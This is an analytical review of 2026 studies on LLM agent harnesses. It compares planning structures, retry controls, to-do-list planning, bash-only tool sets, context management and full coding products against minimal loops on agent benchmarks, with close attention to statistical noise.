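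The best structure varied by model and benchmark. Search worked best for DeepSeek and Qwen on ALFWorld and both web benchmarks, although its lead on Mind2Web was tiny and DeepSeek did just as well there with plain ReAct. All three models did best with hierarchical planning on SWE-bench. Gemma also did best with hierarchical planning on ALFWorld and the other web benchmark, but did best with a predefined plan on Mind2Web.

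Hierarchical planning beat ReAct on SWE-bench by 5.8 points with DeepSeek, 15.1 with Qwen and 16.3 with Gemma. If we treat these three models as a sample of models in general, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from about −2 to 27 points. It is encouraging that planning led with all three, but three models are too few to establish that it leads in general.

Predefined plans beat ReAct with all three models on ALFWorld. This is surprising because the planner has no information about where objects are, and Xu and colleagues had expected planning in advance to be impractical there. But each subtask in this version gets its own small loop, in which the model can look around before it acts, so the design is closer to a series of short ReAct agents than to ReWOO.

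Something other than planning may therefore have helped. Gemma solved only 11% of the ALFWorld games with ReAct but about 50% or more with every enforced structure, which suggests that the model had trouble with the plain loop. For most models, the harness requires tool calls during the executor's first turns. If this requirement applies to each new executor, a design that starts one for every subtask triggers it repeatedly, rather than once as in a single loop. Testing a ReAct agent that restarts every few steps without a plan would show how much of the gain comes from the restarts.

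### Good plans, unfinished plans and blocked tests

Plans that looked better did not reliably lead to better results. Another language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. In the runs it scored, DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 with both the sequential structure and ReAct with a plan, but DeepSeek solved 64% of games with the first and 48% with the second. With search, its plans averaged 2.53, but it solved 91% of games. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan score and success was never above 0.18, so the score explained at most about 3% of the variation in outcomes. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a correlation. A judge may also undervalue search plans because they are only short outlines.

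Hierarchical planning had the highest success rate on SWE-bench, even though DeepSeek completed only 16% of its planned steps and Qwen 27%. Some of those steps may have been impossible, because Oota and colleagues' harness doesn't let agents run tests on SWE-bench. One hierarchical plan they print includes running tests four times.

That restriction also limits what the SWE-bench results can show about ReAct. A coding loop normally edits a file, runs a test and reacts to the result, but here it could only read and edit code, with a limit of 24 steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, gives success rates of 73.7–79.0% for V4-Flash on this benchmark, depending on how much the model reasons. Alibaba Cloud reports 73.4% for Qwen. Both figures are at least 29 points above the best result for the same model in Oota and colleagues' harness, a larger difference than any between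 their designs on SWE-bench. Planning might help less, or more, where the agent can test its work. (Gemma is an exception. Alibaba Cloud reports only 17.4% for it, less than it achieved with hierarchical planning.)

### When advice does help

Plans written by people can help even if the agent is free to ignore them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 trials by SWE-agent, a coding harness whose prompt contains a four-part plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. They ran four models with this plan, without it, and with six variations of it.

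All four models solved fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much of the same workflow without it, and large for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success with all four models. This fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the history grows. Oota and colleagues might have seen a larger effect if they had repeated the plan in this way.

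The two experiments also gave their agents different kinds of advice. SWE-agent's plan contains a workflow that some models do not follow on their own. In Oota and colleagues' experiment, the model that carried out the task also wrote the plan, so the plan may have added little to what the model would have done anyway.

Poor advice can lower performance. When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction to reproduce the bug from the plan, the models did worse than with no plan. But much of DeepSeek-R1's drop came from malformed tool calls, which appeared on 349 tasks. The changed prompt seems to have disrupted how this model used the harness, so DeepSeek-R1's result is weak evidence about the value of reproducing bugs.

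Repeated trials removed many apparent effects of the plan. In 96 cases, a model at first solved a task without the plan but not with it. Only 31 of these cases remained when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments. In another test, moving the reproduction step after the patch seemed to raise DeepSeek-V3's total from 191 solved tasks to 196. When the test was repeated, the success rates were 38.3% with the standard plan and 38.0% with the new order.

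### The oracle and its retry-matched control

Since the best structure varied between benchmarks, it might also vary between tasks. To estimate how much an agent could gain by choosing the best structure for each task, Oota and colleagues calculated the success rate of an "oracle" that solves a task if at least one of the four structures solved it. On average, the oracle scored 11 points higher than the best single structure in the ten pairings for which they also ran a control.

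But the oracle gets four attempts at each task, so the fair comparison is with repeated attempts using one structure. If two structures have the same chance of success as each other on every task, trying both is no better than trying one of them twice. But suppose each structure suits a different half of the tasks, succeeding on 80% of those and 20% of the others. One attempt with each structure then succeeds at least once 84% of the time, compared with 66% for two attempts with the same structure. If the oracle did much better than the retries, that would therefore be evidence that different tasks need different structures.

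Oota and colleagues ran the best structure for each pairing three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

| Benchmark | Model | Best structure | Best structure, one attempt | Best structure, three attempts | All four structures, one attempt each | All except search, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | Search | 91.8 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 89.8 |
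| ALFWorld | Qwen | Search | 79.6 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 84.3 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | Hierarchical | 60.0 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 78.1 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | Search | 5.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | Search | 5.2 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | Predefined | 14.7 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | Hierarchical | 44.2 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | Hierarchical | 33.0 | 44.9 | 44.5 | 41.5 |
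| WebArena | DeepSeek | Search | 58.0 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| WebArena | Qwen | Search | 57.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 55.7 |

Three attempts with the best structure came within 3 points of the oracle in every pairing, and the average difference was close to zero. Nearly all of the oracle's advantage could therefore have come from its extra attempts.

The oracle has four attempts and search has three, which favors the oracle. But one attempt with search already includes three or four complete plans, so three attempts run about ten plans, compared with six or seven for the oracle.

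The fairest test uses the four pairings in which search was not the best structure. There we can compare three attempts with one structure to one attempt with each of the three structures other than search. Repeating the best structure won all four times, by 2 to 4 points. (For DeepSeek and Qwen on ALFWorld, the paper's text gives 96.3% and 89.6% for three hierarchical attempts. Its table has exactly these figures for two attempts with search, so they may be an error.)

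This doesn't prove that every task suits the same structure. The other structures are weaker on average, which could hide a small benefit from variety. Running all four structures several times on every task would show whether some tasks consistently favor a structure that does worse overall.

### Models did not choose the right structure

Oota and colleagues also let each model choose the structure for each task. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek solved 72% of the games this way, compared with 92% when it always used search. Letting the model reason before choosing lowered its success rate from 72% to 66%.

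To test whether the choices contained any information about individual tasks, the researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks. This preserves how often the model chose each structure but breaks the link to particular tasks. The real choices scored between 2.5 points below and 0.9 points above the shuffled ones, and none of the ten differences was significant.

The ten tests leave out Gemma on SWE-bench and WebArena, and WebArena may be an exception. Gemma solved 43.2% of the WebArena tasks when it chose the structure itself and 37.8% with its best single structure. Choices unrelated to the task can't be expected to beat the best single structure, so if both figures are right, Gemma chose well.

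Showing the models eight examples of tasks with their best structures helped in most cases. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for DeepSeek on ALFWorld. Examples can produce such a gain even if the model doesn't match structures to tasks, because they can also lead it to choose the stronger structures more often.

Choosing a structure was also hard in a simulation of a power grid. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) used the same four structures to ask 40 simulated electricity users to reduce their consumption. Ordinary code built the schedules, so the experiment tested the structures rather than a model's ability to write plans. Search had the lowest cost in all five runs of the basic scenario, but predefined and sequential planning each did best in some of 144 varied scenarios. A statistical model trained to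 choose among the structures did no better than always using sequential planning. A later version first ruled out structures that were too slow for the deadline. On average, its choices cost 29.0 units more than the best possible choices, compared with 28.7 for a simple rule based on the deadline.

### Three ReAct attempts against search

The oracle test gives planning structures extra attempts. To find out how much of search's advantage comes from trying several plans, Oota and colleagues also gave ReAct three attempts and used the same judge to pick one. The judge receives no information about which attempts succeeded. A model first writes three to six yes-or-no criteria based only on the task, and the judge checks a summary of each attempt against them.

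The next table compares this control with search. The "any of three" column shows what a perfect judge could have achieved. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct, one attempt | ReAct, judge picks from three | ReAct, any of three | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
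| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

With both models, three ReAct attempts and a judge did as well as search on SWE-bench. Without this control, Qwen's 12-point gain in success rate with search would have seemed to come from planning.

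Search kept a clear advantage on ALFWorld and WebArena. On ALFWorld, search with DeepSeek scored 32 points higher than picking the best ReAct attempt for each game would have. If the ReAct attempts had been independent, with a 44% chance of success on every game, at least one would have succeeded 82% of the time, but the actual figure was 60%. ReAct evidently tended to fail repeatedly on the same games. Search prompts the model for plans that differ meaningfully, for example by looking for an object in different places. This should help in a game where the main difficulty is finding things.

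The WebArena result has a different explanation, at least for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's three ReAct attempts included a success about as often as search succeeded, but the attempt the judge chose was no more likely to succeed than a single attempt. Search used the same judge and got 58.0%, so its attempts must have succeeded more often or the good ones been easier to recognize. Search also had more attempts on WebArena, averaging 4.0 plans for DeepSeek and 3.8 for Qwen. Its lead over judged ReAct there is 15–23 points in the paper's text but 13–19 in the table.

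### Simple retries on HumanEval

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how much a missing retry baseline can matter. It used HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues measured pass@k. Papers had reported leading HumanEval scores for several elaborate agents, but Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared such an agent with simple retries of GPT-4.

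They tested Reflexion and two other agents: LDB, which runs a program step by step to find bugs, and LATS, which searches through alternative solutions. The simple baselines had no planning or critiques:

- Retry calls the model up to five times at temperature 0 and stops when a program passes the example tests supplied with the problem.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 and then 0.5 on later attempts.
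- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table shows average accuracy over five runs and the average cost of one run over all 164 problems.

| Agent | Accuracy, % | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3 | $6.36 |
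| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0 | $134.50 |

Warming matched LDB at less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored 5 points lower. With older versions of the models, warming scored 90.6% and LDB 91.2%, so the main result did not depend on one model version.

These baselines stop when the example tests pass, and separate tests then determine the score. Unlike pass@k, they don't require knowing the correct result, so a user with similar tests could do the same. Oota and colleagues' agents had no such tests on SWE-bench and relied on a judge, which lost 10 of the 13 points that DeepSeek could have gained from three ReAct attempts.

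GPT-4 solved 90% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, which leaves little room for a more elaborate design to help. Kapoor and colleagues therefore left open whether planning and reflection are useful on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. Oota and colleagues' retry control suggests that search added little on SWE-bench, at least when agents could not run tests. In their ALFWorld results, however, a more elaborate agent beat retries by a wide margin.

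### Choosing the winner afterward and matching the compute

Oota and colleagues' main comparisons use the "best fixed" structure, which they identified from the same results. This favors planning in two ways. The highest of four noisy averages is partly due to luck, and a user with a new task would not know which structure to choose.

We can estimate the second effect from the success rates. Across the twelve pairings, the best structure in each beat ReAct by an average of 17.8 points. Using the same structure in every pairing gave an average lead of 14.5 points for search, 13.7 for hierarchical planning, 7.4 for sequential plans and 6.4 for predefined plans. Planning therefore still beats ReAct on average without picking the winner each time, but much of the lead comes from ALFWorld. On the other three benchmarks, the average lead is 6.9 points for search and 6.4 for hierarchical planning,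 compared with 10.1 for the winners picked afterward. Oota and colleagues ran each structure three times, so they could also have chosen the best one from the first run and scored it on the other two.

Unequal computation is harder to correct for. Hierarchical planning and search generally made more model calls and generated more tokens than the other designs. More tokens did not always mean more success, since for two of the models, search beat hierarchical planning on ALFWorld with fewer tokens. The published counts also leave out input tokens, which can account for most of an agent's cost, as they did in τ-bench.

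The retry control for search also gives a rough check on hierarchical planning, which had no control of its own. Compared with three judged ReAct attempts, hierarchical planning's lead with Qwen shrinks from 17.9 to 5.0 points on ALFWorld, from 15.1 to 2.6 on SWE-bench and from 6.3 to 0.9 on WebArena. With DeepSeek, it still leads by 31.4 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on WebArena, but by only 3.2 on SWE-bench. The standard error of each SWE-bench difference is about 1.5 points across runs on the same tasks, and with three runs per design, neither SWE-bench lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. A proper control would give ReAct the same total number of tokens as hierarchical planning, including input, and let it use them for longer attempts or more attempts.

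## Planning and tools switched on and off inside one coding agent

Oota and colleagues' SWE-bench agents could not run tests, so it remained unclear how planning affects a coding agent that can check its own work. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built one harness and varied its planning, tools and context handling separately, rather than comparing complete coding products.

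The harness runs a ReAct loop of up to 300 steps. Fan and colleagues tested it with Nvidia's Nemotron-3 at three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and with Mistral-Medium-3.5. They used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are command-line jobs such as optimizing a database query. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues produced version 2.1 by repairing 28 faulty tasks in the previous version (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026).

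Of the experiment's 176 settings, 160 vary context management. Only eight turn planning off, one for each combination of model and benchmark, and another eight remove most of the tools.

### A to-do list that stays in view

"Planning on" means the model has a tool, `update_plan`, which stores a to-do list. If a task needs about three or more steps, the prompt tells the model to write the list first. The model should keep exactly one item in progress and mark each item as completed when it is done. The harness shows the current list before every turn, without keeping old copies in the history.

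```
plan = empty
repeat at most 300 times:
    thought, action = model(history, plan)
    if action is "finish": stop
    observation = run(action)    # "update_plan" replaces the plan
    history = history + thought + action + observation
```

Nothing forces the model to follow the to-do list, but it can revise the list at any time and sees it on every turn, unlike the plans that Oota and colleagues added to ReAct's prompt. Turning planning off removes the tool, the instructions and the list, but the model can still plan in its thoughts. The experiment therefore measures the effect of this to-do list, not of planning in general.

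The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved, planning off | Solved, planning on | Cost, planning off | Cost, planning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 | 25.2 | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| SWE-bench | Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 | 44.0 | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| SWE-bench | Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 | 65.8 | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| SWE-bench | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0 | 68.6 | $4.65 | $3.14 |
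| Terminal-Bench | Nemotron-3 30B | 9.0 | 13.5 | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench | Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1 | 28.1 | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench | Nemotron-3 550B | 46.1 | 44.9 | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Terminal-Bench | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 39.3 | 37.1 | $3.71 | $2.22 |

Planning nearly doubled the 30B model's success rate on SWE-bench. None of the larger models solved more tasks with planning on either benchmark, but planning lowered the cost per SWE-bench task by about 30% for the two strongest models.

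### Weak models stop early and strong ones keep checking

To find out what planning changed, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each turn, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or checking the fix. Three people checked a sample of 15,610 labels and agreed with about 94% of them.

Without planning, the 30B model stopped after a median of 5 turns on SWE-bench, and 68.6% of its trials ended before it had edited any code. With planning, the median rose to 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%. Perhaps the unfinished items in the plan made the model less likely to stop.

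The whole gain came from these extra edits, with no sign that the fixes themselves improved. Among trials in which the 30B model edited code, about 43% succeeded without planning and 35% with it. The rate was probably lower with planning because the model attempted harder tasks that it would otherwise have abandoned.

It might therefore have worked just as well to have the harness prompt the model to continue whenever it stops before editing anything. Testing this would show whether the list does more than keep the model working. The comparison also lacks a control that spends the same amount on retries. At these prices, the 30B model could make about four attempts without planning for the cost of one with it, and choosing among them might recover some of the 11.6-point gain.

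The two strongest models, by contrast, almost always edited something with or without planning, but without it they spent many more turns checking their work afterward. Planning shortened the median SWE-bench trial from 108 turns to 74 for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. It also reduced the average input per model call by 12% and 15%, respectively, because shorter trials build up less history. Fewer calls and shorter inputs together account for the lower cost.

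Fan and colleagues call the skipped checks redundant, and failures at the checking stage did not become noticeably more common with planning. Their share of unsolved tasks fell from 8.1% to 7.0% for the 550B model and rose from 5.9% to 7.1% for Mistral. Some of the skipped checks may still have been useful, since both models solved slightly fewer tasks with planning.

The 120B model doesn't fall clearly between these two patterns. With planning, it cost more and ended 24.4% of SWE-bench trials without an edit, compared with 15.6% without planning. But when planning was combined with other ways of managing context, that share ranged from 16.6% to 21.6%, so the 24.4% may be partly due to chance.

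### Which planning differences exceed the noise

Fan and colleagues ran each setting once, at temperature 0. They compared settings task by task with the exact McNemar test and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%. The only significant effect of planning was the 30B model's gain on SWE-bench.

That gain is statistically significant. The model solved 126 tasks with planning and 68 without it. Even in the least favorable case, where the two runs had no solved tasks in common, χ² would be (126 − 68)²/194 = 17.3, far above the threshold of 3.84. The Terminal-Bench gain, from 8 tasks without planning to 12 with it, is not significant. Even if planning had gained four tasks and lost none, the exact test would give *p* = 0.125.

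A difference of fewer than six tasks cannot be significant on Terminal-Bench, even if every change is in the same direction. Six of the 89 tasks is 6.7 percentage points, more than any of the planning differences there.

On SWE-bench, the larger models' differences of 0.4 to 2.6 points look small compared with the gaps Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. The eight runs with a context window of 96,000 or 128,000 tokens give a more direct comparison. The four ways of managing context hardly changed how the agents behaved at those sizes, so the runs are almost reruns of one agent with planning on.

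| Model | Eight similar runs with planning, average % solved | Range | One run without planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 24.4 | 23.2–26.0 | 13.6 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.5 | 43.2–46.2 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 66.3 | 65.0–67.4 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 67.8 | 66.2–68.8 | 69.0 |

The standard deviation among the eight runs was about 1 point for every model. Without planning, each of the three larger models did slightly better than in any of these runs. Their scores were on average 1.6 points above their eight-run averages, with a standard error of about 0.6 points if we treat the eight runs as true reruns. Planning may therefore slightly lower these models' success rates on these 500 tasks, although no single comparison shows it. Planning is unlikely to raise the rates by several points.

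The same measure supports the savings on SWE-bench but not those on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, the 550B model cost $1.97 to $2.64 per task in the eight runs with planning and $3.31 without it, and Mistral's costs with and without planning were just as clearly separated. On Terminal-Bench, Mistral's apparent 40% saving is the difference between $3.71 without planning and $2.22 in an unusually cheap run with it. Its other runs with planning cost $2.79 to $4.16, so the true saving could be much smaller.

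In these results, planning helped one weak model a great deal but did not raise the success rate of three stronger models. That is not enough to show that planning generally becomes less useful as models improve. The 30B model's early stopping may be a quirk of that model or of temperature 0, which sharply lowered another model's success in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment. Oota and colleagues' weakest model, Gemma, gained nothing on SWE-bench when they added a plan to its ReAct prompt.

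### A command line instead of eight tools

The full set has eight tools. Seven of them read, write, edit, list or search files, or fetch web pages, and the eighth, `bash`, runs any shell command. In the bash-only setting, the model must use `bash` for everything except updating its plan and recalling old output. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with planning on.

| Model | SWE-bench, full tool set | SWE-bench, bash only | Terminal-Bench, full tool set | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
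|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

On SWE-bench, the differences for the 30B model, the 550B model and Mistral were all significant. On Terminal-Bench, only the 30B model's was.

The 30B model kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only trials ended after such calls, and the average trial fell from 71 turns to 15. The interface didn't match the tool calls the model had learned in training. Some models had a similar problem with ReAct's text format in AgentArch.

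For the 550B model, removing the tools raised success and cut the cost by about half on SWE-bench and 30% on Terminal-Bench. The model wrote more code at a time, and on SWE-bench its median largest edit grew from 18 lines to 54. It also went back to already-edited files less often there, 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. The 3.6-point gain on SWE-bench is the smallest of the significant differences, but it is more convincing because the bash-only run scored 3.1 points above the average of the similar runs, about three times the standard deviation.

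The gain on Terminal-Bench is less certain. It amounts to five tasks, and the eight similar runs with the full tool set ranged from 34.8% to 44.9%. Removing the tools also shortened the 550B model's median trial from 47 actions to 31, which may have helped it finish more tasks in time. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed trials on this benchmark ran out of time, and that a much longer limit closed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4.

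With only a command line, Mistral's solve rate was 23.2 points lower on SWE-bench but 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench gain could be due to chance, but the difference of about 30 points between the two effects is too large for that. Removing the other tools may have hurt less on Terminal-Bench because Mistral used them less there. With every tool available, it used `bash` for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench and only 40% on SWE-bench.

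Nearly all of Mistral's loss on SWE-bench came from trials in which it never edited code, whose share rose from 1.2% to 32.8%. When it did edit code, it succeeded about 68% of the time with bash alone and 69% with the full tool set. As with the 30B model and planning, the change mainly affected whether the agent attempted a fix.

Besides removing tools, the bash-only setting loses two safeguards and uses a different prompt. With the full set of tools, the harness blocks edits to files that the model hasn't read and automatically checks edited Python files for errors. It does neither for edits made through `bash`. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that any of these changes could have contributed to the results.

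Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, found a similar pattern with stronger models on office work. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Agents with only bash scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher than agents with only specialized tools on the software company tasks, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the others. Unlike Fan and colleagues' full tool set, the specialized tools did not include a shell.

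Mak and colleagues' comparison of bash alone with bash plus specialized tools is the closer match. The scores differed by at most 2.2 points, with no detectable gain from the extra tools, and bash alone used 26–54% fewer tokens. These models evidently didn't need the specialized tools, but the researchers wrote the software company's 60 tools themselves, and a better set might have helped more.

### Context management matters when space runs out

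Fan and colleagues compared an agent that stops when its history no longer fits in the model's context window with four ways of shortening the history. The methods were to delete old tool output, delete it but let the model recall it, summarize old turns, or combine all three. With a window of 32,000 tokens, they raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved by an average of 35.7 percentage points. Without them, the agent ran out of space on 79% of tasks. With a window of 128,000 tokens, it ran out on only 9%, and the average gain from the methods fell to 2.7 points. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8. The methods thus help mainly by letting trials continue, and they help little when the whole history fits. The combined method was usually the cheapest. Models rarely recalled deleted output, and the option to recall it did not raise success. Fan and colleagues tested planning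 and tools only with the combined method and the largest window. A to-do list that survives when the harness deletes old history might be more useful in a small window.

### An explicit plan for a robot arm

*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested planning with a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a simulated robot arm using images from two cameras. With explicit planning on, an extra model call divided the task into subtasks, and the model then carried them out in order. With explicit planning off, the model planned and acted in the same loop.

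Each setting covered 20 tabletop tasks with three trials each. Explicit planning lowered the success rate from 65.0% to 61.7% and raised the average time from 13.9 to 16.5 minutes. The difference in success is two trials out of 60. Its standard error is about 9 percentage points if the trials are independent, so planning could still substantially raise or lower the success rate.

The comparison also slightly favors the agent without an explicit plan. Wu and colleagues changed one part of the harness at a time and carried the best setting forward, so they reused the 65.0% from their preceding test of models and reasoning levels as the baseline for planning. It was the highest score in that test, so it was probably a little lucky. Medium reasoning effort had beaten high effort by 58.3% to 51.7% in the same test, which suggests how noisy 60 trials can be.

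Sharper camera images had a much larger effect, raising success from 65.0% to 83.3%. When Wu and colleagues asked the model to estimate where objects were, its answers were off by an average of 9 centimeters, even with the sharpest images and the most reasoning. In failed grasps, the gripper missed by an average of 11 centimeters. The model can correct such errors by looking again after each movement, but not by listing subtasks.

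## A minimal loop against full coding products

Fan and colleagues changed one part of a harness at a time, but users of coding agents have to choose a complete harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han compared three harnesses of very different complexity to see whether switching harnesses changes the success rate more than rerunning the same one.

mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness with a single command-line tool, is a loop of about 100 lines of Python, as Dickson (2026) notes in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with more tools and much longer instructions.

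| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Open | Open | Closed |
| Tools | Command line | Command line; reading, writing, editing and searching files; fetching web pages | Command line; reading, writing and editing files |
| Fixed text sent with every model call | 800 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 16,600 tokens |
| When the history gets too long | The trial ends | Compresses old history | Compresses old history |

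In all three, the model chooses each action after seeing the previous result, so comparing them tests what surrounds the loop, not whether planning beats reacting.

### Seven models, three harnesses and unchanged reruns

Liu and Han split 492 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified into two sets. The hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. The other set has 447 tasks, of which 445 could be scored. Seven models attempted the hard set in every harness, and four of them also attempted the other set. The agents had no network access except to the model.

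Liu and Han also reran every model without changes in at least one harness, and five of the seven models in all three harnesses. Bjarnason and colleagues had shown that identical runs can differ by several points, but most earlier comparisons lacked such reruns. The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run and the average percentage of other tasks solved.

| Model | Hard: mini-SWE-agent | Hard: OpenCode | Hard: Claude Code | Other: mini-SWE-agent | Other: OpenCode | Other: Claude Code |
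|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 | – | – | – |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

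(The last three figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed.)

No harness led with every model. On the hard tasks, each harness had the highest average with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. On the other tasks, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points over four models. The 90% interval is −0.9 to 1.2 for these four models alone, and about −2.2 to 2.6 if we treat them as a sample of models in general. Under either interval, Claude Code has at most a small average advantage over the 100-line loop.

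Claude Code might still help Anthropic's own models a little. With Claude Opus 5.5, it led the other two harnesses by about 2 points each on the 391 shared tasks, with 90% intervals from roughly 0 to 4 points. Neither lead was significant after correction for multiple tests, and Claude Code didn't lead on the hard tasks.

The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash results show why reruns are useful. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correction. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

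### How many outcomes a new harness changes

On the hard tasks, two runs had different outcomes on a median of 13% of tasks, whether they used the same harness or different ones. Switching models changed the outcome on 26%.

Equal percentages don't rule out a modest harness effect. Suppose a task's success rate is *a* in one harness and *b* in the other. The chance that two trials have different outcomes is *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) if they use different harnesses. If they use the same one, the chance is *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) on average over the two harnesses, which is lower by (*a* − *b*)². If a better harness raised every task's success rate by 10 points, switching harnesses would change the outcome only 1 percentage point more often than a rerun would. The similar percentages show that harnesses rarely turn a hopeless task into an easy one, but success rates are better evidence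 about smaller gains.

A more direct check is whether the same harness does better on a task both times it is run. Using a Qwen model, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which one harness solved a task and the other failed in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of these cases, and the successful harness changed in 7. When they compared two models instead, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most differences between harnesses on individual tasks are noise.

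The 45 hard tasks are too few to compare harnesses one model at a time. Two runs disagree on about six of them, the fewest that can give a significant result in McNemar's exact test. A true difference of 13 points would reach significance only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the test detects a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. Detecting a 2-point difference at the same rate of disagreement would take about 2,700 tasks with one run per harness.

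### Where OpenCode fell behind and where it led

The clearest harness effect appeared with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Much of the gap seems to come from a limit of 32,000 tokens on each model response. In 34 of OpenCode's trials, the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit, and the trial ended there. Of these trials, 33 failed and 32 left the code unchanged. Claude Code's responses hit its limit in 52 trials, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended at the limit. mini-SWE-agent's responses never reached the limit.

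Excluding tasks on which either agent stopped at a limit roughly halves OpenCode's deficits, to 3.4 and 4.6 points. Direct tests of the explanation were less conclusive. On 73 affected tasks, a limit of 131,000 tokens raised the number of successful trials from 86 to 99 out of 146 (*p* = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's request to continue raised success on 41 affected tasks only from 58.5% to 63.4%. Rerunning these tasks without changes had already solved most of them, because whether a response hits the limit varies from run to run. The 8-to-9-point gap also comes from a single run of each harness, without the rerun that Liu and Han recommend.

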